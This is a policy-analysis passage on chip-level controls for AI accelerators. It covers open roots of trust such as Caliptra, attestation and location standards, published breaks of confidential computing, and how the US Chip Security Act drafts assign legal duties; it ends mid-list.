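DICE and SPDM describe what a root of trust should do, but each designer still has to build one. Caliptra is a finished design that any company can put into its chip for free. Microsoft, Google and AMD announced it in 2022, and Nvidia joined soon after. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, hosts the circuit designs and firmware. Caliptra measures the chip's firmware, then stores and signs the measurements. It uses DICE for identity and supports SPDM for messages.

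An open design would let a foreign government read the code for a part that Nvidia otherwise keeps secret. The government's engineers could look for a back door or a weak random-number generator before anyone made the chip. They would still have to confirm that the silicon matched the published design and that the designer had connected the part properly to the rest of the chip.

Caliptra also has limits. The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, leaves factory security out of scope, including how a manufacturer protects each chip's secret during setup. Its threat model covers an attacker who has the chip on a bench and cools it with liquid nitrogen, disturbs its power supply or records its radio emissions. The model excludes anyone who removes the package lid, although the specification recommends shielding the fuses. A cloud company can accept that exclusion because guards and cameras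 protect its chips, but BIS could not accept it.

Anyone may contribute to Caliptra, but the four founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). If each company has one vote, any two could block the addition of an operations counter.

Large buyers can nevertheless push a standard into use without a law. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, based on conversations with engineers at the launch, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in all the processor, network and storage-controller chips they bought for their data centres. A chip designer would find it hard to refuse both. But the two companies want to protect their own servers, and have no similar reason to demand a control that reports to BIS.

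### What is missing for governance

Of the things a chip might have to prove, location has come closest to having a standard. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), an IETF text, defines a format for attestation messages with a field for location. The field requires a latitude and longitude, as a satellite receiver would give. A device may also report a position it stored hours earlier, along with the age of the reading.

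A timing check instead gives a maximum distance from a landmark server. The check from Osaka showed only that the Tokyo chip was within 933 km, and it gave the chip no information about its own location. A verifier could enter Osaka's coordinates with an accuracy of 933 km, but a reader might mistake this for an estimate of the chip's position. The *Zero-Trust Sovereign AI* proposal pointed out to the IETF that the format has no way to express a permitted area, or a location without GPS coordinates.

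Two drafts from 2026 address this gap. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026) proposes that the verifier assess the evidence of location and report the geography in its result. This would suit a timing check, since the verifier takes the measurement. *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single proof that a machine has approved software and is inside an approved boundary, because neither fact is enough alone. Both are individual proposals that the IETF's working group has not yet adopted.

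Both drafts are for companies that must keep certain computing in a particular country, and neither is about smuggling. Krishnan works at the bank JPMorgan Chase. A bank that rents a server in Frankfurt wants to know if it moves, and the cloud company has a contract to honor. BIS could use the same format, but it would have to assume that the machine's owner was trying to cheat. It would also need to limit how long a chip may take to sign, because delays make the distance less certain. SPDM has a timeout for replies, but that only sets the longest acceptable wait.

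Nobody has made similar progress on measuring computation. The EAT format has fields for how long a device has been running and how many times it has started, but none for how many operations it has performed. A standard would have to specify which operations count and whether a restart resets the total. Different choices could give very different totals. For example, an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If a developer switched a training run from 16 bits to 8, a meter that counted operations would show roughly the same total, but one that counted clock cycles could show half as much. If chip designers used different methods, BIS could not add their figures together.

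The IETF's engineers recognised a broader version of this problem and concluded that no standard can settle what to measure, or how, across all kinds of hardware and software. EAT therefore standardises only how to report whether a comparison succeeded, failed or did not take place, and the recipient has to ask the provider what the measurement means. That may be enough for firmware, where a fingerprint either matches or doesn't, but a legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations needs a number that means the same thing on every chip.

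The standards also lack a common scale for resistance to tampering. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish low protection, such as ordinary separation between programs, from high protection, which includes hardware defences against people who open the chip or disturb its power supply. But they do not define grades that a chip could claim. Without agreed grades, a chip hardened against physical attack and an unhardened one could both pass the same attestation.

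EAT lets a verifier attach a link to a security certificate, so the format could carry a grade if a testing scheme awarded one. It also has five settings for a chip's debugging access, which could expose the chip's secrets. The fourth, "disabled permanently", still lets the manufacturer turn the access back on, and only the fifth rules that out. Nvidia might prefer the fourth so that it could diagnose faulty chips returned by customers, but a government that distrusted Nvidia would probably insist on the fifth.

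### Work at NIST

NIST held a workshop on secure hardware in January 2026 and published the results in September. *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) lists the participants' priorities, which include tiered levels of assurance, trust models that work across companies, and guidance for AI hardware. Participants also wanted to use cryptographic identities and attestation to follow chips through manufacture and use. Rekhi, Goren and Guo suggest in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* that governments could use pilot programmes and purchasing requirements to make adoption cheaper. These are recommendations from a one-day meeting, and NIST has not turned them into a specification.

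NIST also has a draft on the security of AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as an analysis of threats and security gaps, written in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The draft is meant to protect data centres from attackers, whereas a location check has to work even when the data centre's owner is the attacker.

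NIST does not appear to have announced a project on chip location or measuring computation. Some of the groundwork is coming from much smaller efforts. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), written as part of a mentoring programme for new researchers, reviews existing standards as a first step towards minimum requirements for verifiable data centres.

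### Whether standards should come before the law

In July 2025 seven trade associations asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the Chip Security Act. They included the Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposed the bill again in 2026, and TechNet, which represents technology companies. The associations wanted NIST, with industry's help, to lead a review of feasibility and standards before Congress required any technology. They also asked Congress to give export enforcement agencies more resources in the meantime.

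The associations argued that demonstrations under controlled conditions reveal little about how well a system would work across tens of millions of chips and servers. They pointed out that many data centres have no internet connection, or only an occasional one. They also feared that rushed features would create security holes and that companies would build incompatible systems.

The last point is persuasive. If Congress gave designers six months to report locations, each would probably invent its own format, and BIS would have the translation problem described above. The associations are also right that nobody has tested location checks at scale against people trying to cheat. But a review can't fully answer that objection, because a large-scale test requires many chips to run the check. In their letter, the associations set no deadline for the review and did not promise to support a mandate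 if the technology passed.

The delay this would cause depends on who writes the standard and how much they want it. The first version of SPDM came quickly. Firmware Security's *DMTF releases Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) spec* (2019) reported an early public draft in May 2019, and DMTF published version 1.0 that December. Caliptra's four companies took about 16 months to get from their announcement to version 1.0, which came out in February 2024. In both cases, companies were building something they wanted for their own products.

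Broader agreement took longer. The IETF had a draft of its attestation roles, *RATS Arch & Terms* (2020), in March 2020, but finished the document only in January 2023, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC 9334 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023). The document defines roles but no messages. The EAT format went through more than 30 drafts before its publication in April 2025. NIST released a draft report on confidential computing in February 2023 and had not finalized it in 2026, according to NIST's *Hardware Security*.

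International approval is slower still. SPDM became a global standard in February 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), more than six years after version 1.0. Companies were already using it by then; Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, included SPDM.

If the computing power of Nvidia's chips kept doubling every 10 months, as in the estimate Petrie cites, it would grow about twelvefold during a three-year review. Most of those chips would leave the factory without any feature the review recommended, although firmware updates could add a simple location check later.

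The companies that would have to obey a mandate would also have a large say in the standard. DMTF credits 41 people with the current version of SPDM, and all of them work for companies, including eight for Intel. That isn't suspicious in itself, since those companies employ most of the people who understand the subject. But the same engineers could let work on an unwelcome feature stall for years without anyone openly opposing it.

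Mueller and Yoo accept that industry can capture a standards body and that nobody has to follow its standards. They still prefer private standards to regulation for AI because the people closest to the technology can respond to changes quickly. They think good procedures and government support can limit both problems. Their argument works better for confidential computing, which customers ask for, than for location checks.

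Congress could instead require a result and leave the method open. A July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Rules Committee, took this approach by defining a "chip security mechanism" to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Its examples included regular audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that kept control of the chips, and location checks based on timing. An operator with no internet connection could choose audits, which addresses one of the associations' objections.

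Such a law is weak because its options provide very different evidence. An auditor who counts servers once a year may miss chips that left the day after the last visit, and might not notice a dummy server. A daily signed reply is harder to fake, but a company could choose the audit because it is easier to pass. BIS would have to specify how often each check must happen and what it must show.

BIS could set those requirements first and let each designer use its own format for results. NIST and the IETF could meanwhile agree on a common format, which BIS could require from a later date. To adopt it, designers would mostly have to change the verifier's software, since the chip's evidence could stay the same. This order would not suit tamper resistance or secure metering, because both depend on circuits that a designer can't change after manufacture. A hasty requirement could lock a poor design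 into millions of chips.

### Who may take part

Chinese companies already help write some of these standards. Engineers from Alibaba and Lenovo contributed to SPDM, which supports China's SM2 digital signatures as well as American ones. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* credits an engineer from Huawei alongside others from Nvidia, Google and the US government. The IETF has no formal membership, and anyone can join its mailing lists.

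US export law limits what members of standards bodies can discuss. Huawei is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. If an American engineer explains controlled technology to a Huawei employee, the conversation can legally count as an export, even in a standards meeting. After Huawei joined the list in 2019, some American companies participated less in standards work because they were unsure what they could say. The Commerce Department exempted some standards work with Huawei in 2020 and extended the exemption to other companies on the list in 2022.

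The exemption covers less sensitive technology and some cryptography, but not the confidential design of an advanced accelerator. The rules also don't generally apply to published material, so Huawei's engineers can read the SPDM specification and download Caliptra. Engineers from Nvidia and Huawei could therefore work together on how a chip should report its location.

The United States and China would find it much harder to agree on grades for tamper resistance than on message formats. Engineers would need to discuss how someone might break into real chips, but Nvidia could not legally show Huawei the unpublished circuits of its latest accelerator, and Huawei would have its own reasons not to show Nvidia the Ascend. China could adopt the same message formats as the United States and still reject an American judgement about how well a chip resists attack.

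## Security specialists: testing whether the control holds

Testers need to know who might attack a chip before they can judge how well it resists attack. Nvidia built the H100's security features to protect cloud customers, but a governance control has to hold against the chip's owner, who can keep the chip for years and buy spares to practise on. O'Gara and colleagues think some controls may need to withstand attackers with the resources of a state.

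### Threats that no supplier covers

Nvidia designed the H100's confidential mode to resist software attacks and "basic physical attacks", but not sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service. But in a marketing post on its developer site, Nvidia promises that the protected environment blocks "anyone with physical access to the servers".

The H100 can't provide that protection by itself. Its confidential mode needs a server CPU with similar protection, usually Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and Nvidia relies on the CPU maker to protect data in the server's main memory. Intel and AMD both exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats they defend against, according to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025). They rely on whoever runs the building to prevent those attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, points out that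 this is usually the company that also runs the server's software. Customers therefore still have to trust that company with physical security, even though the technology is meant to protect their data from its software.

The arrangement came from a commercial choice by chipmakers, who gave up resistance to physical attacks to keep confidential computing fast, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes. Cloud operators therefore have to supply the locks and guards. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation gives no evidence that they have done so. A chip could produce the same signed report in a guarded data center or a smuggler's workshop.

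| What the owner might do | How commercial suppliers treat it | Who could cover it in a governance control |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the check, or cut the network | Nvidia excludes denial of service | The verifier, by treating silence as a failure |
| Attack the server around the GPU | Nvidia relies on the CPU maker, which relies on the building's operator | An inspector, or the maker of a sealed enclosure |
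| Open the chip's package | Nvidia excludes it | The designer and packaging firm, in a later chip |
| Keep running firmware with a known flaw | The customer checks, and withholds its data | The verifier, if the designer revokes the firmware |

A cloud customer can accept the exclusion in the third row because, as Gu and colleagues explain, opening a modern GPU is difficult and likely to destroy it. But an owner with 10,000 chips can accept ruining a few dozen while learning how to open them.

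Some of Nvidia's customers now want protection closer to what a regulator needs. Nvidia has published a design meant to protect a company's secret AI model from the operator when it runs in someone else's data centre. The model's developer, like BIS, needs the chip to be secure against the people who house it.

### Who tests, and what they can see

Chip designers' own security teams have the most access, because they can read the source code and change a circuit before manufacture. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel's statement that its staff found all 21 hardware flaws the company discovered in 2024. But these teams work under release deadlines, and a hardware-security expert told Baker and colleagues that it was "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security.

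An accredited laboratory tests a product against a published standard, using documents and sample chips from the designer, which usually pays for the work. Specialist firms hired to attack a product can see as much as the designer's own staff if the contract allows it. Such contracts appear to be uncommon for hardware. Academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to test their products. But Intel has had partnerships for security reviews, and in February AMD fixed a group of server-processor flaws that its own staff and outside auditors had found (AMD 2026).

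University researchers often work with whatever hardware they can buy. Gu's team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had a server with eight H100s, but its confidential mode supported only one GPU at a time. They could not read the GPU's internal firmware. They reported all their security findings to Nvidia.

A bug bounty pays anyone who reports a flaw. Nvidia had no such programme when Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025, and companies that had one rarely offered more than $100,000, even for the most serious hardware flaws. The secret project in Petrie's threat model has about $1 billion to spend, so it could easily outbid these companies.

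Open designs attract more testing. One of Baker's interviewees described a laboratory that does 90% of its authorised attacks on open-source hardware, because such hardware is easier to study and its designers are more willing to make changes. By that reasoning, Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, should get more scrutiny than the root of trust in the H100.

### What a certificate covers

Three schemes could help test a chip-level control. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and encrypt or sign data. Common Criteria is an international scheme for testing the security claims of almost any computing product. The Open Compute Project, in which data-centre companies share hardware designs, runs S.A.F.E., a programme of firmware reviews.

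| Scheme | Who tests | What they examine | What they could miss in a governance control |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | An accredited laboratory; US and Canadian agencies issue the certificate | Cryptography, handling of keys and, at higher levels, physical protection | Anything outside the module, such as an operations counter |
| Common Criteria | A licensed laboratory under a national authority | The maker's claims, to an agreed depth | Any attack that the claims exclude |
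| S.A.F.E. | An approved review firm | The device's firmware and how the maker develops it | Trojans in the silicon; most tampering by an owner |

Suppose Nvidia built a meter for training runs and got a FIPS certificate for the module that signs the meter's reports. BIS could be fairly confident that the module handled its signing key properly. But the testing laboratory would not have checked whether the meter counted every operation, so the module could still sign a report with the wrong total.

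Common Criteria is easier to adapt. A protection profile lists the threats that a type of product must withstand, and a government could write one that names the chip's owner as the attacker. Laboratories already test smartcards on the assumption that the attacker is holding the card. But a smartcard chip is small and has a narrow function, and an evaluation can take many months, while Nvidia releases a new generation of accelerators about once a year.

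A certificate also applies only to a particular version of a product. If Nvidia fixed a flaw in certified firmware, operators might have to choose between the certified version and the safer one until the laboratory had examined the change. S.A.F.E. handles updates better. Its reviewers publish a short report with the fingerprint of the firmware they examined, which a verifier could compare with the fingerprint in a chip's attestation.

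A certified product can still be insecure. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that protects cryptographic keys, even though it had a high security certification.

### The record of published breaks

Baker and colleagues found several cases of individual researchers with small budgets defeating leading companies' hardware protections. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had failures in secure boot, the check that a device runs only approved firmware. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. One expert said that outside researchers had broken every hardware security module they had obtained. This is worrying for chip-level controls because factories and designers would use such modules to protect the most valuable keys.

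This record probably makes hardware security look worse than it is, since researchers seldom publish failed attacks. Some products have also improved. Owners used to break the locks on their iPhones routinely, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that had gone years without an update. The iPhone is a useful comparison because the attacker is the device's owner, as with a governance control on AI chips. But a chip smuggler would avoid Nvidia's updates, unlike most iPhone owners, who want Apple's.

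Baker and colleagues also criticise Nvidia's GPUs for lacking a part devoted only to security. Gu's later findings suggest that the criticism is partly out of date, since Nvidia designed the H100's SEC2 processor for confidential computing and gave it sole access to the chip's identity key.

Results since the autumn of 2025 bear more directly on attestation. Battering RAM, published that autumn, used a $50 device to break data protection in Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update could fix the flaw. TEE.fail followed in October, cost less than $1,000 and let an attacker forge attestations, according to *Attestable Audit* (2026). Schneier wrote in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that it defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. In September 2026 a team from universities and Google announced DDRop,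 which costs under $200. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it broke memory protection on Intel and AMD processors. On Intel's, an attacker could also make an untrusted machine pass as a trusted one.

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that physical access was outside their threat models. AMD did not plan to fix the weakness behind TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and Intel did not change its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel (2025) noted that some newer processors had a mode that gave extra protection against Battering RAM, one of the earlier attacks. Intel did not plan to list the weakness in the CVE catalogue, the public register of security flaws, so a verifier that used the catalogue to decide which machines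 to distrust would miss it.

TEE.fail also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, but researchers quoted by SecurityWeek traced this to the server CPUs that Nvidia's scheme relies on. A location check in which the GPU signs every challenge with its own key should depend much less on the CPU than proof that a developer ran a particular program on confidential data.

Researchers have also demonstrated remote attacks of the kind that confidential computing is supposed to stop. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks that exposed data on AMD's confidential machines, one of which could also forge attestation reports. TDXRay, published in the spring, let a malicious host infer data from a protected Intel machine. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the fix to developers, who it says should write the protected software more carefully.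 AMD's *TDXRay* says the techniques are known behaviour outside AMD's threat model and gives developers similar advice. An auditor running secret tests on a company's model would therefore have to protect the tests in their own code.

A weakness in the protocol for attested internet connections affects many suppliers, and no chip designer can fix it alone. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that a user could verify a genuine server and still send data to a malicious one. None of the seven safeguards they tried prevented this. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the weakness affected a WhatsApp service, among others, and that an IETF group is bringing formal verification (mathematical proof that a protocol works) into its standards.

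### Disclosure and repair

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer first and wait for a repair before they publish. For a flaw in an AMD processor's firmware, the repair then passes through several companies. AMD released new firmware to server makers for a flaw disclosed in December 2024, and its bulletin, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, told customers to get the firmware from those makers. One server maker, MiTAC Computing, lists the firmware versions that repair the flaw for each of its machines, but the operator still has to install the update.

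This works when everyone wants the flaw fixed, but with a governance control, the last company in the chain may prefer to leave it. Manufacturers sometimes warn large cloud companies about a flaw before telling the public, to give those companies time to prepare. An operator that wanted to cheat could use the warning to attack the control. Nvidia should therefore warn the verifier no later than it warns the operators. The verifier could then set a deadline for the update and reject attestations from older firmware after that date. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk suggests that this step can easily fail. In 2022, Intel machines with known flaws still passed attestation as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

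Manufacturers can sometimes fix attacks that they call out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, but AMD released firmware fixes for it in December 2025. A contract or law could make such voluntary fixes mandatory.

If the flaw is in the circuits or read-only memory, nobody can remove it from chips already sold. Firmware can sometimes work around it, perhaps by turning off the affected feature. Otherwise, the verifier has to give less weight to those chips' reports and rely on other evidence, or someone has to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped roughly that many data-centre GPUs in 2023, and far more are in use now. No government is likely to order the replacement of that many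 chips because of a flawed location check.

Physical security at a site can compensate for weak protection in the chips. Intel suggests that companies show which machines they control, so that customers can judge the physical protection. *Narrowing the Gap* mentions independent certification of a site, with intruder alarms. *Attestable Audit* recommends that a neutral company, such as a cloud provider, host the machine when a developer and an auditor don't trust each other. This would suit a test of a finished model, which needs few chips, but it is much less practical for a frontier training cluster, since the developer would have to move the cluster or hand over control of it.

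### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

Ansari argues that a governance control does not need to be unbreakable, and sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid fees or reports would mostly attack the software, and existing protections can in principle stop them. Criminal groups and others with more money might use physical attacks on selected chips. States have laboratories that can open and alter a chip, but they could not realistically do this to thousands of chips one at a time. For the first two tiers, a control only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against a state, it should leave evidence for an inspector, as the International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and inspections to detect the diversion of nuclear material.

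The chance of catching a cheat can be estimated. Suppose an owner alters a fraction *p* of its servers, and an inspector who examines an altered server recognises it with probability *q*. Then *n* random inspections catch at least one with probability:

- 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

The table applies this to 100 inspections at a company with 100,000 H100s, eight to a server. The last column shows the minimum time the altered GPUs would need to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold.

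| Servers altered | GPUs affected | Caught if the inspector always recognises tampering | Caught if the inspector recognises it half the time | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 99% | 92% | 23 days |
| 0.5% | 500 | 39% | 22% | 231 days |

Inspectors would probably detect large-scale cheating in one round of inspections. They might miss small-scale cheating, but the same training run would then take almost eight months, and they could return during that time. This supports Ansari's argument for rules about very large training runs.

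The argument is weaker if inspectors look only at the chips. TEE.fail, which Schneier describes as a three-minute attack, does not require opening the processor. The DDRop researchers could restore a machine's data after the attack, leaving no sign of tampering. An inspector might find the chip intact and have almost no chance of recognising the attack, however large the sample of servers. The seals would have to cover the whole server. Baker and colleagues also suggest tamper-evident cameras, and data centres already have ordinary ones. They also count switching off an optional security feature as tampering, so a chip would need to record that.

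Low prices also cast doubt on the assumption that physical attacks are too expensive for the lower tiers. At $200 a server, equipment for 1,250 servers with 10,000 GPUs would cost $250,000, while the GPUs would cost $300 million at Baker's price. The cheat would also have to pay for skilled people and their time, but that expense would have to be very high to deter anyone. Ansari's point about scale holds for attacks that must start from scratch on every chip, but not if one laboratory finds a flaw that all the chips share.

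Tamper evidence also does nothing about a smuggled chip that no inspector will see. Preventing anyone from using such a chip would require a lock that still works after years in the owner's possession. No current accelerator has one, and Ansari notes that nobody has tested the leading designs against physical attack. A government should therefore not loosen its export rules on the assumption that a lock will work.

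### Whether a control adds a new weakness

Every feature that gives an outsider information about a chip or power over it could also help an attacker. For example, Nvidia turns off the H100's performance counters in its full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing. A regulator's meter would have to count operations without letting the cloud company read the details. One of the flaws AMD fixed in February 2026 was in an on-chip debugging feature, which an attacker with high-level access could have turned on to reach protected data.

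The risk depends on the control. A location check that uses the H100's existing signing key adds some firmware and a network message. If it fails, BIS may believe a false report, but the operator's work continues. An off-switch is more dangerous because anyone who stole the licensing key, or a government that misused it, could stop many data centres at once. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action.

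They also propose moving some of the checking out of the chip, into separate devices that measure power or record traffic between servers. Engineers could design these for security alone and fit them to existing chips, and a faulty power meter would be much easier to replace than a faulty GPU. But a device inside a rival's data centre could hide a spying or sabotage function, so both sides would have to inspect the design and take apart random samples. The devices would also measure less precisely than the chip itself, though that may be worth accepting for a rule with a wide margin of error.

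### Who pays and who may publish

If Nvidia pays for the tests, it can choose the laboratory, limit what the laboratory examines and withhold the full report. BIS could instead choose the testers and require Nvidia to give them chips, documents and source code. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI security institutes, philanthropists or the Pentagon's research agency could fund the tests, and that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a NIST contest could carry out the attacks. Intelligence agencies have the skill, but one that found a flaw might keep it secret for its own use.

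A small independent effort already exists. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports measurements of an Nvidia H200 that the firm Amodo Design had fitted with instruments, with support from Pivotal Research. Nvidia did not need to provide the chip. Testing the root of trust independently would be harder, because the most useful evidence is in source code that only Nvidia holds.

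Deciding whether to publish an attack is harder. The Battering RAM team released everything needed to build its device, and the DDRop team said it would do the same. This mostly helps cloud customers, who can check the researchers' work and demand better protection. But when a control must resist the chip's owner, the same release would give every owner the tools to cheat, and there might be no fix. If researchers had to stay silent, though, BIS might keep trusting reports that a competent criminal could forge.

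A reasonable compromise would let researchers promptly disclose which guarantee had failed and on which chips, but require them to withhold the tools for a fixed period while the verifier arranged other checks. Nvidia should not set the length of that period, because it sells the chips, and BIS should not set it alone, because it might be reluctant to admit that its evidence was worthless. Researchers would also need legal protection. US copyright law restricts breaking digital locks but exempts good-faith security research, and a law against tampering with chip-level controls would need a similar exemption.

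## Governments: deciding who is legally responsible

No country appears to require chip-level controls on AI accelerators yet. The United States is closest. A bill called the Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some way of checking whether exported AI chips have ended up in countries such as China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version in May 2025, and it is now part of the annual defence bill, whose negotiated text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. The House and then the Senate still had to vote on it, and the president would have to sign it.

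The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also covers water projects and forest management. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so sponsors attach measures that might fail alone. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill has more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. They do not describe the deadlines or exemptions, but they quote a former White House official who said that negotiators had softened another chip measure in the bill, the MATCH Act. The Chip Security Act may therefore have changed too. The most detailed public account of what each party would have to do is a draft from June 2026.

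### How the bill changed

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Export licence holders had to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce also had to study ways to check what work a chip was doing and to change how illegally obtained chips functioned, which could have led to an off-switch.

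In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Under the main changes, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Commerce would have a year instead of 180 days and would no longer have to require location verification. It could accept any mechanism that reliably showed whether someone had diverted the chip, including audits of the buyer's site.

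The Act's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, then offered a longer version as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. The March version would have made Commerce require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version would make it do so only as far as is consistent with its own recommendations to Congress, which must be cost-effective and preserve American technological leadership. If Commerce recommended weak measures, it could write a weak rule and still comply with the law.

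| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Any mechanism that allows a reliable check for diversion |
| First deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Who reports problems | Licence holders | Whoever Commerce names, if it requires reports at all |
| Who supplies records | Licence holders | Anyone from the chip's designer to its distributor |
| Stronger measures later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
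| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to alter them | Not on the list for study; no duty to require a kill switch |
| Foundries | No exemption | Exempt from the mechanism requirements, unless they also design the chip |
| Waiver | None | Allowed, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

Some of the changes made the bill stronger. Under the May 2025 version, a licence holder had to report only if it came across credible evidence of a problem, so a company that didn't look for problems would have had nothing to report. Under the June draft, Commerce could require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when the chip stopped responding.

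The June draft would also require less precise location information. Under the May 2025 version, a chip licensed for Malaysia but found in Thailand would have been in the wrong place. The June draft would require checking only whether the chip has gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another that Commerce adds. Timing-based location checks suit this requirement because they can rule out China without identifying the city.

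### Who would have which duty

The June draft attaches the requirement to the chip and does not name a company that must meet it. Commerce would have to ensure that any covered product has a mechanism when someone exports it, re-exports it from one foreign country to another or transfers it to a new user in the same country. The draft also requires Commerce to ask for public input on which "categories of persons" the requirement applies to. Congress would be leaving legal responsibility largely to a regulation not yet written.

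The draft does settle some questions about which chips it covers. It covers chips above the performance limits in the export rules if they are designed or marketed for AI data centres. It leaves out gaming cards, CPUs and network switches, and it does not apply to any chip inside the United States. A regulator therefore could not use it to check how much computing an American developer had used to train a model.

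Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 1,000 Nvidia accelerators, in servers that Supermicro builds. The June draft would divide the work roughly as follows.

| Party | What the draft requires or allows | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, through BIS | Must choose the acceptable mechanisms and write the rule; may keep a register of chips, their locations and their users | Whether it will keep the register |
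| Nvidia | Likely to have to supply any mechanism that needs firmware; may have to supply records | Whether it is responsible after another company exports the chips |
| TSMC | Exempt from the mechanism requirements; may have to supply records | Whether BIS would ask for production counts |
| Packaging and test firm | May have to supply records | Whether it counts as a firm that "fabricates" chips, and so is exempt |
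| Supermicro or a distributor | If it exports the servers, likely to have to show that the chips have a mechanism; may have to supply records | What it must do if Nvidia's mechanism fails |
| Malaysian operator | May have to supply records | Whether it must run the checks, and how BIS would punish a refusal |

TSMC's exemption makes sense for a location check, because TSMC cannot write or sign Nvidia's firmware. If BIS asked, TSMC would still have to help it learn how many chips exist, and the separate foundry due-diligence rule would still apply. Samsung and Intel both design and manufacture chips, so neither would be exempt for a covered chip of its own design. The exemption would be a mistake for a control that depended on the factory, such as a procedure for securely putting secret keys into chips, because BIS could not use this law to make TSMC follow it.

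BIS could demand records from people involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution or export. It could therefore ask Nvidia, the packaging firm, Supermicro and the operator for the same serial numbers and look for differences. In the May 2025 version, it could have asked only companies with a licence or other authorisation, which would usually have excluded the factories. But in both versions BIS "may" keep a register, so a future administration could decide not to keep one.

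Resale could make this division of responsibility awkward. If the Malaysian company sold 200 of its accelerators to another company in Kuala Lumpur, the sale would be an in-country transfer, so the chips would need a mechanism. The seller could not add a location check without firmware from Nvidia. If Nvidia no longer supported those chips, the seller would have to arrange an audit or keep them. Because the requirement applies only when someone exports or transfers chips, most of the AI chips already in foreign data centres would fall outside the law until their owners exported or transferred them.

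The draft also states that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the chip, or any mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). Nvidia could meet the first requirement with firmware, without redesigning its circuits. But the limit on physical changes covers only location verification, so Commerce might still require tamper-evident parts later. The wording also does not forbid Commerce from requiring these mechanisms, and another clause preserves its other enforcement powers. Lawyers could argue about whether Commerce might require them under older export law.

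### Four ways to comply

The June draft lists four kinds of acceptable mechanism, only one of which has to involve the chip:

1. Regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site.
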